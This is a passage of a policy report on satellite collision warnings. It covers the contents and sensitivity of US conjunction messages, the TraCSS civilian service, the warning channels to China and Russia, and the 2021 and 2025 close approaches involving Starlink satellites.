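|---|---|---|
| Time of closest approach | Predicted date and time | How long it has to act |
| Miss distance | Overall gap, and its vertical, forward and sideways parts | Where the separation is smallest |
| Relative velocity | Speed and direction of one object relative to the other | The angle of the encounter, needed for the probability |
| Probability of collision | A single number and the method behind it | Whether the approach exceeds its own limit |
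| Identity | Catalogue number, name and type of both objects | Whether the other object is debris or a satellite |
| Status, manoeuvrability and size | Details that operators can enter themselves | Whether the other satellite can move, and how big a target the two objects make |
| Contact | Link to the other operator's entry in the directory | Whom to call |
| Position and velocity | Six numbers for each object | A starting point for testing manoeuvres |
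| Covariance | A matrix for each object | Its own calculation of the probability |
| Tracking record | Number of observations used, and roughly when the last one took place | Whether to wait for better data |

An operator that has the position, velocity and covariance of both objects can calculate the effects of many possible manoeuvres itself instead of guessing. It can then send only the best one to the military, which checks it against everything else in orbit. The operator can also recalculate the probability of a collision using the true size of its satellite or a better estimate of its orbit.

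Space Command also emails operators that have left a contact address for close approaches. The email contains the miss distance, collision probability and time, with a link to the full message.

### What the military withholds

The military also screens satellites against objects missing from the public catalogue. When the center had checked a proposed manoeuvre, the operator knew that the new path was clear of secret objects too, without being told where they were.

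The United States also keeps its raw tracking measurements secret. It publishes the types and locations of its sensors, but the measurements would reveal how small an object each sensor can detect and how precisely. Borowitz and colleagues note that neither the United States nor the European Union regularly shares sensor data outside its own system. They see combining measurements from several networks as the most direct way to make predictions more accurate, so this secrecy reduces safety. The Department of Defense also does not release the space weather information it supplies to the Commerce Department's system.

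Until recently the United States also withheld its precise catalogue. In 2010 Strategic Command considered its accurate orbits so sensitive that it showed an object's orbit only to operators whose satellites that object was approaching. The Commerce Department now publishes precise predicted positions for the catalogued objects on its public website once a day, so researchers and rival governments can use much better orbits than before. It does not publish the covariance needed to calculate a probability of collision.

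### How a warning can expose secrets

The covariance is both useful and sensitive because it shows how well the United States can track an object. A small covariance for a faint piece of debris shows that American sensors detect it often and clearly, while a large one suggests that they have difficulty tracking it. A series of messages about one approach would show how quickly the estimate improves, and the tracking record would help show when the sensors last detected the object.

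An operator can learn even more from messages about its own satellite. It usually knows the satellite's true position, so it can measure the error in the American prediction. It could also move the satellite without telling anyone and time how long the messages take to reflect the new orbit. That delay would help a military planner estimate how long a satellite could evade American tracking.

The most delicate case is a secret American satellite that comes close to a Chinese one. China could use the position and velocity in one full message to find the secret satellite again until it next manoeuvred. Even the bare warnings of early 2010 would have partly exposed it, because an operator that knows where its own satellite will be can add the three parts of the miss distance to that position and locate the other object at that moment. Bird does not explain how the center handled such cases.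 The safest course for the military would be to move the secret satellite and send no warning, if the satellite has the fuel and the move does not attract attention.

Restricted accounts limit what any one recipient can learn. In 2010 operators had to list the satellites they could maneuver, and the center linked each account to that list. Space Command now links a newly launched satellite to its operator's account once it has identified the satellite. Only the operator's authorised users can read messages about it. A Chinese operator cannot look up the covariance for an American satellite that is nowhere near its own, and it sees data on a piece of debris only when that piece comes close to one of its satellites.

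This protection weakens as fleets grow. If China registered all 1,506 satellites it had in orbit in mid-2026 and each received the average number of messages, China would get nearly 100,000 messages a day, a large sample of American tracking performance. The ban on passing data to others would not help much, because the government that the United States worries about could itself own the satellites. American officials could close the accounts, but that would deny safety data to the operators of satellites whose debris could hit American ones.

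Operators have secrets too, and their registration forms and later files go to a foreign military. An operator can mark its satellite's details as private on Space-Track, which hides them from other operators but not from Space Command. Section 2274 requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 60 days if a foreign or commercial operator withholds data for fear of disclosure.

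### The move to the Commerce Department

A civilian agency might seem a less threatening partner, and the United States has been building a civilian service, though for other reasons. The Department of Commerce's Office of Space Commerce is developing the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). Breaking Defense's *Appropriators restore funding for Commerce's TraCSS spacewatch effort* (2025) describes the system's purpose as freeing the military to watch for threats from adversaries in orbit. For now, TraCSS runs alongside Space-Track. The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that the military will eventually stop routinely providing the services that TraCSS offers, but will keep maintaining the authoritative catalogue.

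TraCSS began serving a first group of operators in September 2024. The office planned to open it fully in January 2026, but in December 2026 it is still a pilot project. The Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026) page lists 94 participating organisations, up from 17 in February, with more than 15,600 satellites. That is equal to about nine-tenths of the active satellites McDowell counted in October, and SpaceX, one of the participants, operates most of them. An unnamed industry source quoted in FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty* considers the system essentially operational and does not understand why the office has not declared it so.

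Jewett (2026), in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*, attributes the delay to money. The White House tried to cut almost all of the office's funding for fiscal 2026, but Congress gave it $52.5 million. For 2027 the administration asked for $11 million, about 80% less. ISS Tracker's *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS* reports that the department wanted to stop development while it worked out a new operating and financial structure. But Taylor Jordan, who heads the office, told a House subcommittee that work on TraCSS would continue under that budget. According to ISS Tracker's *House bill restores funding for TraCSS*, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill in May 2026 with $50 million for the office.

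The new structure may include fees. The 2018 directive required Commerce to provide free basic safety information, but an executive order of December 2025 removed that requirement. In ISS Tracker's *Commerce Department budget proposal revives concerns about TraCSS*, Jordan explains that the order did not require the office to charge users but allowed it to consider doing so. The office still says it aims to give operators worldwide free access. A fee would be a particular obstacle for Chinese and Russian operators, who already have political reasons not to register with an American agency.

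The Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Data and Information Policy* (2025) allows Chinese and Russian operators to register. Any company, government or international body with the legal power to decide how a spacecraft operates can open an account, whatever its nationality. The office can close an account at any time, without notice and for any reason. Governments can also open accounts to monitor all the satellites affiliated with their country. Fourteen have done so, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, but not China or Russia.

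A Chinese operator that registered would have to accept unusual openness. Under the TraCSS policy, the office encourages operators to submit their predicted positions and planned manoeuvres, and it publishes whatever they submit for anyone to use. It shares reports of technical faults and of manoeuvres still under consideration only within the US government, which may use them for purposes other than flight safety. On Space-Track, by contrast, an operator can share its plans with the US military alone.

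The same openness lets operators receive warnings without registering. TraCSS uses the military's emergency criteria, and the office posts an alert on its public website for every approach that meets them. It also tries to contact the operators directly, registered or not. Section 2274 is less of an obstacle here because it restricts what the Secretary of Defense may give to recipients outside the US government, and Commerce is part of that government. Officials no longer have to decide whether to give a rival the basic alert, since anyone can read it online. The full message, with the covariance, still goes only to registered operators and governments.

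Civilian officials have also discussed tracking data with China. SpaceNews reported in October 2023 that Richard DalBello, then head of the Office of Space Commerce, had met Chinese counterparts that month at a space congress in Baku, as part of an American effort to learn more about other countries' tracking systems.

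## Getting a warning to Beijing and Moscow in time

Operators may not see an alert on a public website in time, because they have at most 72 hours before a close approach. The United States has therefore also needed a way to reach the people who control the satellite. It has e-mailed most operators directly since early 2010, but its warnings to China and Russia continued to go through diplomats for several years after that.

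### The embassy route

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Conflict resolution in space*, Frank Rose of the State Department describes how a warning reached Beijing. The operations center in California sent it to the Pentagon, which sent it to the State Department, which sent it to the US embassy in Beijing. The embassy gave it to a contact at the Chinese foreign ministry, and a similar chain began on the Chinese side. Warnings to Russia also went through the State Department and often through the Russian foreign ministry.

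Bird wrote in 2010 that a handful of governments had asked the State Department to act as a go-between. He did not name them, but China and Russia were presumably among them, since by the end of 2014 they were the only countries still receiving their warnings this way. The arrangement let a foreign ministry see everything that the American military sent to its country's satellite operators.

A leaked but unclassified cable, US Embassy Beijing's *Talking Points Delivered* (2009), describes how the embassy passed on news of the collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. Three days after the collision, an embassy officer telephoned the international cooperation department of the China National Space Administration (CNSA), the civilian space agency. The embassy also wrote to the foreign ministry's Americas division. The officer asked whether Chinese trackers had detected the collision, but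 the CNSA official did not know. According to the cable, the military ran China's tracking network and probably did not share such information with CNSA.

General John Hyten, then head of Air Force Space Command, said that the diplomatic route sometimes took too long, but he gave no figures. A hypothetical case shows how easily it could use up most of the 72 hours. In October, Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington, so the two capitals share no ordinary office hours. Suppose the State Department sends a warning at 5 p.m. on a Friday, which is 5 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, with the full 72 hours remaining. If an official at the foreign ministry first reads it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 52 hours have passed. That leaves 20 hours for the ministry to find the operator and for the operator to decide and act. Duty officers may have passed warnings on much faster, but only if every office in the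 chain had one.

By Monday the prediction would also be out of date. With an update every eight hours, there would be six newer estimates, and each would have to be sent through the same offices as the first. One of them might show that the danger had passed.

A late start also requires a larger manoeuvre. If a satellite changes its speed along its path by Δv, its position along the path shifts by roughly 3·Δv·t after a time t. A 1 km shift requires a Δv of about 1.5 mm/s with 60 hours left, 4.6 mm/s with 20 hours left and 46 mm/s with two hours left. Even 46 mm/s is small for most satellites with thrusters. The more serious problem is having less time to wait for better tracking and to check that the new path is clear of other objects.

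The diplomats had a steady flow of warnings to handle. *Nearly 400 satellite crash notices sent to Russia, China* (Clark, 2011) reports that the Air Force sent 147 to China and 252 to Russia in about a year, or roughly one every two and a half days for China and one every day and a half for Russia. In 2013, the only way the United States could warn China of a possible collision was to send the notice to a Chinese fax number and hope that someone would read it, according to *Renew Space Dialogue with China* (War on the Rocks, 2022).

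### China asks for direct delivery

The two governments agreed on a shorter route in July 2014, at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, an annual meeting of senior officials. The Chinese foreign ministry promised to supply e-mail addresses for the Chinese organizations that operate spacecraft and assess close approaches, so that the US Department of Defense could write to them directly. The State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2014) lists the agreement as item 87.

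On 5 December, Hyten announced that China had asked for the warnings to go straight to its operators. According to SpaceNews, he promised that the Air Force would do this the next time it saw a possible collision involving a Chinese satellite. Although the change was small, Hyten was delighted and called it "a big deal because they asked."

In Breaking Defense's *China Reaches Out To US For Space Data*, Dean Cheng, an expert on the Chinese military at the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, thought the People's Liberation Army most likely wanted to remove an unnecessary link because data on close approaches quickly lose their value. The army could also compare the American predictions with those from its own improving sensors and learn what the Americans saw that it did not. In return, the United States might find out which Chinese organisations handled tracking data. Cheng was almost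 certain that a military department would receive the warnings, and doubted that CNSA would get them directly.

The date of the first direct warning is unclear. In a formal diplomatic note from its UN mission in Vienna, *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (2022), the United States says that it has given the Chinese government flight safety information, including emergency warnings, since November 2014. That date presumably refers to the direct arrangement, because the Air Force had already sent China well over a hundred warnings by mid-2011. But in December 2014 Hyten still described direct delivery as something for the next close approach. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Now Has a Space Hotline With China*, Rose told the Financial Times in November 2015 that the old route had been in use until nine or ten months earlier. That would put the change in early 2015. The accounts are consistent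 if China supplied an address in November 2014 and the first direct warning followed a few weeks or months later.

According to Defense News, Hyten stressed that the arrangement would change only the final address and delivery time of the warnings, and that China would get the same data as before. In July the two governments had postponed deciding who in China could use Space-Track, where the military posts its more detailed messages. A Chinese operator could therefore learn of a danger sooner but would still lack the data to judge the risk itself. The July text also covered only warnings from the United States to China, and did not require China to acknowledge them or send any of its own.

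### The "space hotline"

In November 2015, news outlets reported that the United States and China had set up a space hotline. Gizmodo called it a phone line and compared it to the one set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. The best account comes from Rose (2020), who led the American side of the talks. In *Managing China's Rise in Outer Space*, he describes a direct link between the Joint Space Operations Center and the Beijing Institute for Telecommunications and Tracking, meant to give China faster predictions of close approaches and faster warnings. He does not mention a telephone or any role for the link in a military crisis.

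Neither government appears to have published a document establishing the link, and Rose himself cites the Financial Times as his source for it. On 1 December 2015, less than two weeks after the newspaper's report, he spoke about space debris and ways to build confidence between countries at a workshop in Beijing that the United States hosted with China, Laos and Russia. The published text, *Promoting the Long-Term Sustainability and Security of the Space Environment* (Rose, 2015), does not mention a hotline, although it would have been an obvious example of confidence-building.

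Later statements make it very unlikely that the two countries had a hotline in the ordinary sense. In February 2022 a Chinese spokesman said China was ready to establish a long-term means of communication with the United States. American officials replied, in Breaking Defense's *US awaits answers after China cries foul over purported sat threat* (2022), that China had taken no steps to set up a hotline and had not asked for a data-sharing agreement. They urged China to use the contacts it had already named. In April 2024, GovExec's *Space Force* (2024) reported that the Space Force still wanted a hotline to China. The 2015 link was probably the 2014 e-mail arrangement with a specific Chinese office, or a modest improvement on it.

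The United States and China began a Civil Space Dialogue in 2015 and held separate talks on space security in May and December 2016. The foreign ministry led the Chinese side in the security talks, and officials from the defence ministry and CNSA took part. This brought together the people who received American messages and the people who might act on them. But the security talks lapsed after the second meeting, and by early 2022 the civil dialogue had not met since November 2017. The e-mail link continued, but the two sides had no regular meeting at which to correct an address or ask why nobody had replied.

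### The Russian channel

The United States had much more experience talking to Russia about space than to China. It told Moscow about the 2009 collision through diplomatic channels, and by 2011 the two governments were discussing safety measures for crewed and uncrewed missions. Rose said that year that the warnings built confidence and could lead to other measures, including contacts between the two militaries. Brian Weeden of Secure World Foundation told Defense News that American experts also knew the patterns of Russian launches and satellite operations, which made misunderstandings less likely than with China.

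China got a direct channel before Russia did. Defense News reported in December 2014 that warnings to Russia still took the longer route through the State Department. None of the American officials quoted at the time explained why. Russia had annexed Crimea that March and the United States had cut back military contacts, so it was a bad year for either side to propose a new military link. Russia may also not have asked for a direct channel.

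The United States kept sending warnings despite a much worse break in relations with Russia. In April 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said the United States still regularly warned both Russia and China when one of their satellites was at risk. Defense One's *US-China mil-to-mil thaw reaches space* (2024) reports his remarks but not how the warnings reached Moscow. If they still went through two foreign ministries, Russian operators were losing time that Chinese operators had been able to save since about 2015.

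Hostility between the United States and Russia does not rule out a direct military channel. During the war in Syria, their forces kept a line open to avoid accidental clashes. Lieutenant General John Shaw, then deputy commander of US Space Command, later cited it as evidence that countries on bad terms can still talk for the sake of safety, though he was arguing for better communication with China.

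### Replies from China

Before 2014, the Chinese never acknowledged the warnings that came through the State Department. For years after the direct channel opened, they still did not acknowledge them. Shaw said in 2023 that "a couple" of Chinese e-mail addresses were registered with Space-Track and that the command wrote to them when a Chinese satellite had a close approach. "We never get a response," he said, according to Payload's *US Urges Open Comms With Beijing in Orbit*.

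This silence is hard to interpret. Chinese controllers may have read the warnings, checked them against their own data and moved their satellites without telling anyone. The messages may also have gone unread, or reached an office that did not pass them on. China made a similar complaint about the United States in 2021, during a dispute over close approaches to its space station. It said it had sent several e-mails and received no answer, while American officials said they had no record of any attempt to contact them. Both statements could be true if the e-mails went to the wrong address.

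Whiting gave a more hopeful account in April 2024, saying that China had twice contacted the United States on its own initiative about space safety in roughly the previous six months. He also said that his command did not "always" hear back when it sent information to China, which suggests that it sometimes did. Air Transport World's *Space Command Boss Wants Military-To-Military Communications With China* notes that Whiting did not reveal what the two messages were about. They may therefore not have concerned close approaches.

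The timing suggests that politics affected China's willingness to write about satellites. China broke off military talks with the United States in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries resumed them at the end of 2023, and officers met in Hawaii to discuss safety at sea and in the air a few days before Whiting spoke. If China's willingness to write depends on military relations, the channel is least reliable when tension is high and a collision would be easiest to mistake for an attack.

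A more specific message came in October 2025, when CNSA contacted NASA about a possible collision between one of its satellites and one of NASA's. It asked NASA not to maneuver its satellite while China moved its own. Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, described the exchange the next day at the International Astronautical Congress in Sydney. He said NASA had for years sent notes to the Chinese when it expected a close approach, and this was the first time they had contacted NASA. Drew was speaking only about NASA, and Whiting's two messages had gone to the military, although the event is sometimes described as China's first contact of this kind with the United States.

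SatNews reports that CNSA had found the close approach itself. If so, China predicted it without an American warning, found the right people to contact, and told them what it would do early enough for them to hold their course. Payload's *China Calls NASA On Orbital Conjunction* adds that Chinese officials at the congress expressed concern about crowding in low Earth orbit. China was building its own large satellite networks by then, so it had more satellites to lose and more reason to talk to other operators. A single exchange does not show that such contact has become routine, and neither report describes an agreed procedure for the next one.

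### What the Wolf Amendment allows

NASA works under a restriction that does not apply to the military. Since 2011 Congress has included the Wolf Amendment, named after Representative Frank Wolf, in its annual spending laws. The 2020 version, which Rose quotes, bars NASA and two White House bodies, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Space Council, from using their funds to cooperate or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China or Chinese-owned companies, unless a later law specifically authorises it.

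The agencies can still work with China if they first consult the FBI and certify that the activity will not harm American national or economic security. They must also certify that it will not involve knowing contact with Chinese officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The certification must reach the FBI and the appropriations committees of both houses of Congress 30 days before the activity begins. An emergency warning gives only 72 hours' notice, so NASA could not go through this process for each close approach.

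SatNews says that the October 2025 exchange took place under a "space safety" exception to the amendment. The 2020 text that Rose quotes has no such exception. Congress may have added one since, or NASA may have certified safety contacts in advance as a group. Its lawyers may also have concluded that warning another operator of a possible collision is not the kind of coordination Congress meant to forbid. Whatever the legal basis, Drew's account shows that the amendment had not stopped NASA from sending notes to China.

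The amendment is a bigger obstacle to the measures that would make such notes work better. NASA officials had to send Congress a certification in advance even to attend the Civil Space Dialogue, which the State Department hosted. They would probably need one to negotiate rules with CNSA on which satellite should move, or to hold a joint exercise. Charles Bolden, a former head of NASA, has said that Congress should relax or reverse the restrictions. Supporters of the law point out that the Chinese military controls the civil space programme, so cooperation with CNSA could help the armed forces. That objection is weaker for an exchange about a single close approach, because NASA would only have to reveal where its own satellite is going.

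The amendment does not name the Departments of Defense, State or Commerce, so it cannot be the reason that warnings to China were so slow before 2014 or drew so few replies afterwards.

### What a working channel needs

The sender of a warning must first know whom to contact. In 2010 the operations center lacked contact details for about 70 of roughly 1,000 working satellites, and a 2012 presentation published by UNOOSA, the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, lists databases of operators' contacts as an aim of international cooperation. The "direct" link of 2015 ended at a single institute in Beijing, which still had to find the right control room. That was manageable for a small fleet, but China's fleet has since grown much larger, and military units, civilian agencies and companies all operate parts of it. Contact details also go out of date. China reorganised its military space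 forces in 2015, the year the link began, and any such change can leave a warning in the inbox of someone who has changed jobs.

The address must also belong to a desk staffed at all hours, because a manoeuvre or new tracking can reveal a danger with only a few hours left, rather than three days. The staff on duty need the authority to wake whoever can order a manoeuvre.

The standard conjunction data message already provides a shared format. China's difficulty has been access to it, and in February 2022 the State Department was still urging China to open and maintain a free Space-Track account. The full message only describes the approach, so two operators with working satellites also need an agreed way to tell each other which of them will move, as CNSA did in October 2025.

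Finally, the recipient has to acknowledge the warning. Without a reply, the sender cannot tell whether the message went astray or the operator read it and acted on it. American officers then have to guess whether to try another route, and if a Chinese satellite might hit an American one, the American operator has to guess whether the Chinese satellite is about to move. In 2014 Cheng predicted that Chinese officials would communicate directly with Americans very little in peacetime and not at all in a crisis. An automatic receipt would require much less of them than a conversation, because it would confirm that the warning had arrived without revealing who had read it or what they planned to do.

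## Acting on a warning when both satellites can move

An operator that receives a warning can wait for better data, move its satellite or accept the risk. The United States leaves that choice to the operator. It told the United Nations in 2022 that Space Command provides its analysis to operators "to support their decisions on collision-avoidance manoeuvres", in the English text quoted in Listner's *China, Article V, Starlink, and hybrid warfare*. American officers do not know how much fuel a Chinese satellite has left or what its mission can tolerate, and they cannot force its operator to follow instructions.

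American operators have the same freedom. Victoria Samson of Secure World Foundation told Breaking Defense that the United States has no national threshold at which an operator should move, and no rule on which of two working satellites should do so. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, finds that no probability of collision strictly requires a manoeuvre anywhere in the world, and that countries have not agreed on how, where or when to make one.

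### Waiting, moving or accepting the risk

A manoeuvre uses fuel that the satellite may need later to hold its orbit, and it can interrupt service while the satellite turns and fires its thrusters. The new path may also bring the satellite close to another object. Four large operators (SpaceX, Amazon Leo, Eutelsat and Iridium) produced the 2026 edition of *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* with help from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. It advises moving if the probability of collision still exceeds the usual limit of 1 in 10,000 at the last moment when the operator can commit to a manoeuvre, provided that the data are good enough to act on. If a collision would probably create more than 50 fragments, it suggests considering a limit of 1 in 100,000.

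Waiting until that last moment usually saves money. Suppose again that a satellite is worth $200 million and a manoeuvre costs $20,000, and that the probability of a collision is 1 in 1,000 two days before the approach. Accepting the risk costs an average of $200,000. Another day of tracking has a 95% chance of showing that the objects will miss and a 5% chance of raising the probability to 1 in 50. If the operator manoeuvres only when the probability rises, and the later, larger manoeuvre costs $40,000, waiting costs an average of $2,000.

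This assumes that the satellite can still move a day later. If the late manoeuvre fails with probability q, because of a thruster fault or a missed radio contact, waiting costs another $200,000·q on average, so moving at once is cheaper if q is above 9%. Silverstein (2023), in *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*, points out that agile satellites can wait for the best data, but not those that need several orbits to get out of the way. A slower satellite may therefore start to move before anyone else sees a reason for it, and a suspicious government could misread the manoeuvre.

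The operator must also decide how far to move. The four companies recommend reducing the collision probability to about 3 in a million if the limit is 1 in 10,000. In the earlier example, a 200 m miss with uncertainties of 100 m and 50 m gave a probability of about 1.4 in 1,000. Solving 0.01·exp(−½(x/100)²) = 0.000003 gives x ≈ 400 m, so the operator would have to double the miss distance. It would then typically check that the new path creates no other serious approach within 48 hours of the original one. Some satellites can also turn their narrow side towards the other object, which reduces the probability without changing the orbit.

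### Why two operators can both make the wrong choice

Unlike debris, another working satellite can also respond to a warning. Suppose satellites A and B, each worth $200 million, have a 1 in 1,000 chance of colliding if neither moves. If exactly one moves, at a cost of $20,000, the risk practically disappears. If both move without telling each other, assume that they move apart half the time and move the same way the other half, in which case the original risk remains. The table gives the average cost to each operator in thousands of dollars.

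| | B holds its course | B moves |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds its course** | A 200, B 200 | A 0, B 20 |
| **A moves** | A 20, B 0 | A 120, B 120 |

Each operator should hold course if it expects the other to move, and move if it expects the other to hold course. Both outcomes in which exactly one satellite moves are stable, but each operator prefers the one in which the other operator moves its satellite. Game theorists call this a game of chicken.

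Without communication, each operator has to guess whether the other will move. If B moves with probability q, A's average cost in thousands of dollars is 200(1 − q) for holding and 20(1 − q) + 120q for moving. These are equal at q = 0.6. If both operators move with that probability, neither moves in 16% of cases and both move in 36%. The average cost is $80,000 each, compared with $20,000 for the two together if they had agreed who should move. The chance of a collision is still about a third of what it would be if neither moved. An operator that knows nothing about the other's habits faces much the same uncertainty, even though real operators do not choose at random.

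A rule can settle in advance which satellite moves. Under the four companies' guidelines, the operator of a satellite passing through other orbits on the way to its own should coordinate with the operators already working there. Those operators get more say in who moves, since the newcomer created the problem. An operator with agile or highly automated satellites may still prefer to move them itself. No Chinese or Russian operator has signed the guidelines.

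An announced plan also works if the other operator reads it and the first one keeps to it. Once A has published an ephemeris that includes its manoeuvre, B's best choice is to hold. An Amazon official quoted by The Space Review said in October 2025 that Amazon and SpaceX, which compete to sell satellite internet, share ephemerides and manoeuvre plans. Without a rule or a published plan, a short message is enough. Werner (2025) reports in *China and U.S. take initial steps toward space-traffic coordination* that CNSA sent such a message in October 2025, recommending that NASA "hold still".

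An operator can benefit from silence if it is known never to answer or move, because the other operator then has to make every manoeuvre. But if the silent operator sometimes moves without notice, the other can no longer rely on it to hold its course, and both are worse off.

### The Chinese space station and two Starlink satellites

In July and October 2021, China moved its crewed space station to avoid SpaceX's Starlink satellites. It complained in a diplomatic note to the United Nations dated 3 December, and Pekingnology's *China Space Station conducted evasive manoeuvres to avoid collisions* reproduces the English text. The station was orbiting at about 390 km. Starlink-1095 began descending from about 555 km to about 382 km in May and came close to the station on 1 July. Starlink-2305 was changing its orbit when it approached the station on 21 October. China wrote that the "manoeuvre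 strategy was unknown" and that it could not easily assess the errors in the satellite's predicted orbit.

Jonathan McDowell used American tracking data to confirm both close approaches and both station manoeuvres. SpaceNews reports that three astronauts were aboard each time. The station moved about three and a half hours before the predicted pass in July, and almost 19 hours before the one in October. According to McDowell's later analysis, quoted in The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision*, Starlink-1095 also seems to have made a small avoidance manoeuvre in July, at around the same time as the station. If so, both spacecraft moved, apparently without their operators communicating, as in the bottom right-hand case in the table.

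In October Starlink-2305 was climbing and does not appear to have made an avoidance manoeuvre. Two months earlier, SpaceX had told American regulators that it took responsibility by default for moving its satellites out of other operators' way. The satellite's software may have calculated a risk too low to require a manoeuvre, or the station's early manoeuvre may have removed the risk. China could not have known what the satellite would do. The four companies' guidelines give 6 km a day as an example of a slow climb. At that rate, a satellite that kept climbing for those 19 hours would end up nearly 5 km higher, and about 270 km further back along its orbit, than one that stopped climbing at the start.

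The US Mission to the UN in Vienna replied on 28 January 2022. According to the English text that Listner quotes, Space Command "did not estimate a significant probability of collision" in either case, and it sent no emergency warning because the approaches did not meet the emergency criteria. The United States also said it knew of no Chinese attempt to contact Space Command, SpaceX or any other American body before the complaint.

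On 10 February 2022, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian answered that the United States was "in no position to unilaterally set a threshold" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2022*, 2022). He added that Chinese authorities had e-mailed the American side several times "after the incidents" and received no reply.

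#### How close the satellites came

China, the United States and SpaceX had not published the miss distances when The Space Review examined the dispute. McDowell first estimated that the October pass was within 3 km, and later that it would have been within 1 km if the station had not moved. But he used the simplified public orbits, whose errors can exceed the difference between those figures. His work shows that the encounters happened, but not whether they met criteria that require a miss distance under 1 km and a collision probability above 1 in 10,000.

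Both governments may have judged the October encounter reasonably. If SpaceX had given the US military the satellite's planned path, American analysts could have predicted a safe pass with some confidence. Chinese controllers did not know whether the satellite would keep climbing or stop, so moving a station with astronauts aboard was sensible. The American figure may also have been calculated after the station moved, when the risk would have been lower.

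Silverstein suggests that China may accept less risk than the United States, that the two countries' sensors may differ in accuracy, or that their software may give different answers. Estimates of the same collision risk can differ widely. In April 2021, a dead weather satellite and an old rocket body passed each other without colliding. The European Union's tracking partnership had put the chance of a collision at one in five, while other analysts had put it at one in fifty.

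#### Who sets the threshold

Brian Weeden of Secure World Foundation and Jessica West of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organisation, both told Breaking Defense that China was right on this point. No single operator or country can decide for everyone what counts as too close. The United States can choose when to send its own warnings, because it provides the service, but it cannot decide how much risk Chinese astronauts should accept.

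The American criteria also seem loose for a crewed spacecraft. Space Command said that it used the same criteria whether or not people were on board. NASA watches a box around the International Space Station that is 4 km deep and 50 km long and wide, and considers whether to act if a tracked object is due to enter it. A satellite passing within 1 km of that station would be well inside the box, so NASA would have looked closely at such a pass, whereas the military might not have warned China of one under its own criteria. This supports China's objection to the threshold, but it does not prove that the Starlink satellites endangered the Chinese station.

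#### The missing messages

Zhao said that China sent the disputed e-mails after the incidents, so even by its own account China did not try to agree with SpaceX beforehand on who would move. American officials, who had no record of the e-mails, asked China for contact details for its human spaceflight team and for its calculations of the two approaches. On 23 February Space Command was still waiting for an answer. Only the original e-mails, with their dates and addresses, could show what went wrong.

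Bill Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president, said in November 2021 that the company checked for approaches to the station and told the State Department about them, "but I don't know what happens after." He did not say whether SpaceX had reported these two cases. If it had, the information could have been lost in Washington before it reached the channel to Beijing.

Listner considers the complaint a form of legal warfare, meant to discredit Starlink because of its military value. China invoked Article V of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires countries to report "phenomena" that could endanger astronauts. He argues that the word refers to natural events, and that China should have used Article IX, which lets a country request consultations with another. China also waited more than a month after the October pass to complain, which he sees as a sign that it exaggerated its concern. However,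 the treaty does not define "phenomena", and the station did move twice. China may have wanted both to protect its astronauts and to embarrass a rival.

Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing and a former missile engineer, rejected a theory popular with critics of the United States that its military had used Starlink satellites to spy on China's space station. Zhou's *China needs Nasa, SpaceX hotline to avoid space collision scares* reports that Wu proposed a data-sharing agreement and perhaps a hotline. He also thought the late complaint revealed weaknesses in how China shares flight information.

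The argument led China to begin publishing the station's basic orbit every day in February 2022, so other operators could see roughly where it was. But the political dispute continued, and SatNews (2026) reports that China raised the 2021 incidents again at the United Nations around the start of 2026.

### A newly launched satellite passes Starlink-6079

In December 2025 SpaceX complained about a close approach to one of its Starlink satellites. CAS Space, a Chinese launch company, had launched nine satellites from Jiuquan in north-western China on 10 December, Beijing time. About two days later, one of them passed Starlink-6079 at an altitude of 560 km. Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink engineering, said the distance was about 200 m and that, as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated the deployment with operators of satellites already in orbit.

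CAS Space replied that it chose its launch times to avoid known satellites and debris. In a second statement, reported in Ma's *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*, it said its mission was already over if the approach took place about 48 hours after the satellites separated from the rocket. It said any further coordination was up to the satellites' operators. According to Slashdot's *SpaceX Alleges a Chinese-Deployed Satellite Risked Colliding with Starlink*, McDowell thought this reasonable because two days is longer than launch companies usually check.

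American tracking data confirmed a close approach over the eastern Pacific early on 12 December. Republic World (2025) reports that McDowell could not tell which of the nine satellites was involved. The satellite may not have been Chinese, since the rocket also carried satellites for foreign customers, according to China in Space's *SpaceX Alleges Close Approach of China-Launched Satellite to Starlink Constellation*.

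Cao Meng is a vice president of Emposat, the Chinese company that provided tracking and control for nearly all the satellites on the launch. He told Ma that the 200 m figure needed checking because the Americans had to track Chinese objects from outside and their accuracy was uncertain. His objection is fair, especially for a satellite that has just separated from eight others. It is also a good argument for sharing data, since the satellite's own operator could have supplied a better estimate of its orbit.

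CAS Space and SpaceX each described part of the same gap in collision checks, after the launch company's checks had ended and before trackers had identified the new objects, which often takes days. The guidelines that SpaceX later signed call for new operators to send their first ephemerides within 12 hours of deployment if possible, so that others can check for collisions before the catalogue is complete. Nicolls thanked CAS Space for engaging and said he looked forward to better coordination on future launches. Cao thought that companies could not solve the problem alone and that governments needed to agree on rules.

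### SpaceX asks every operator to publish its plans

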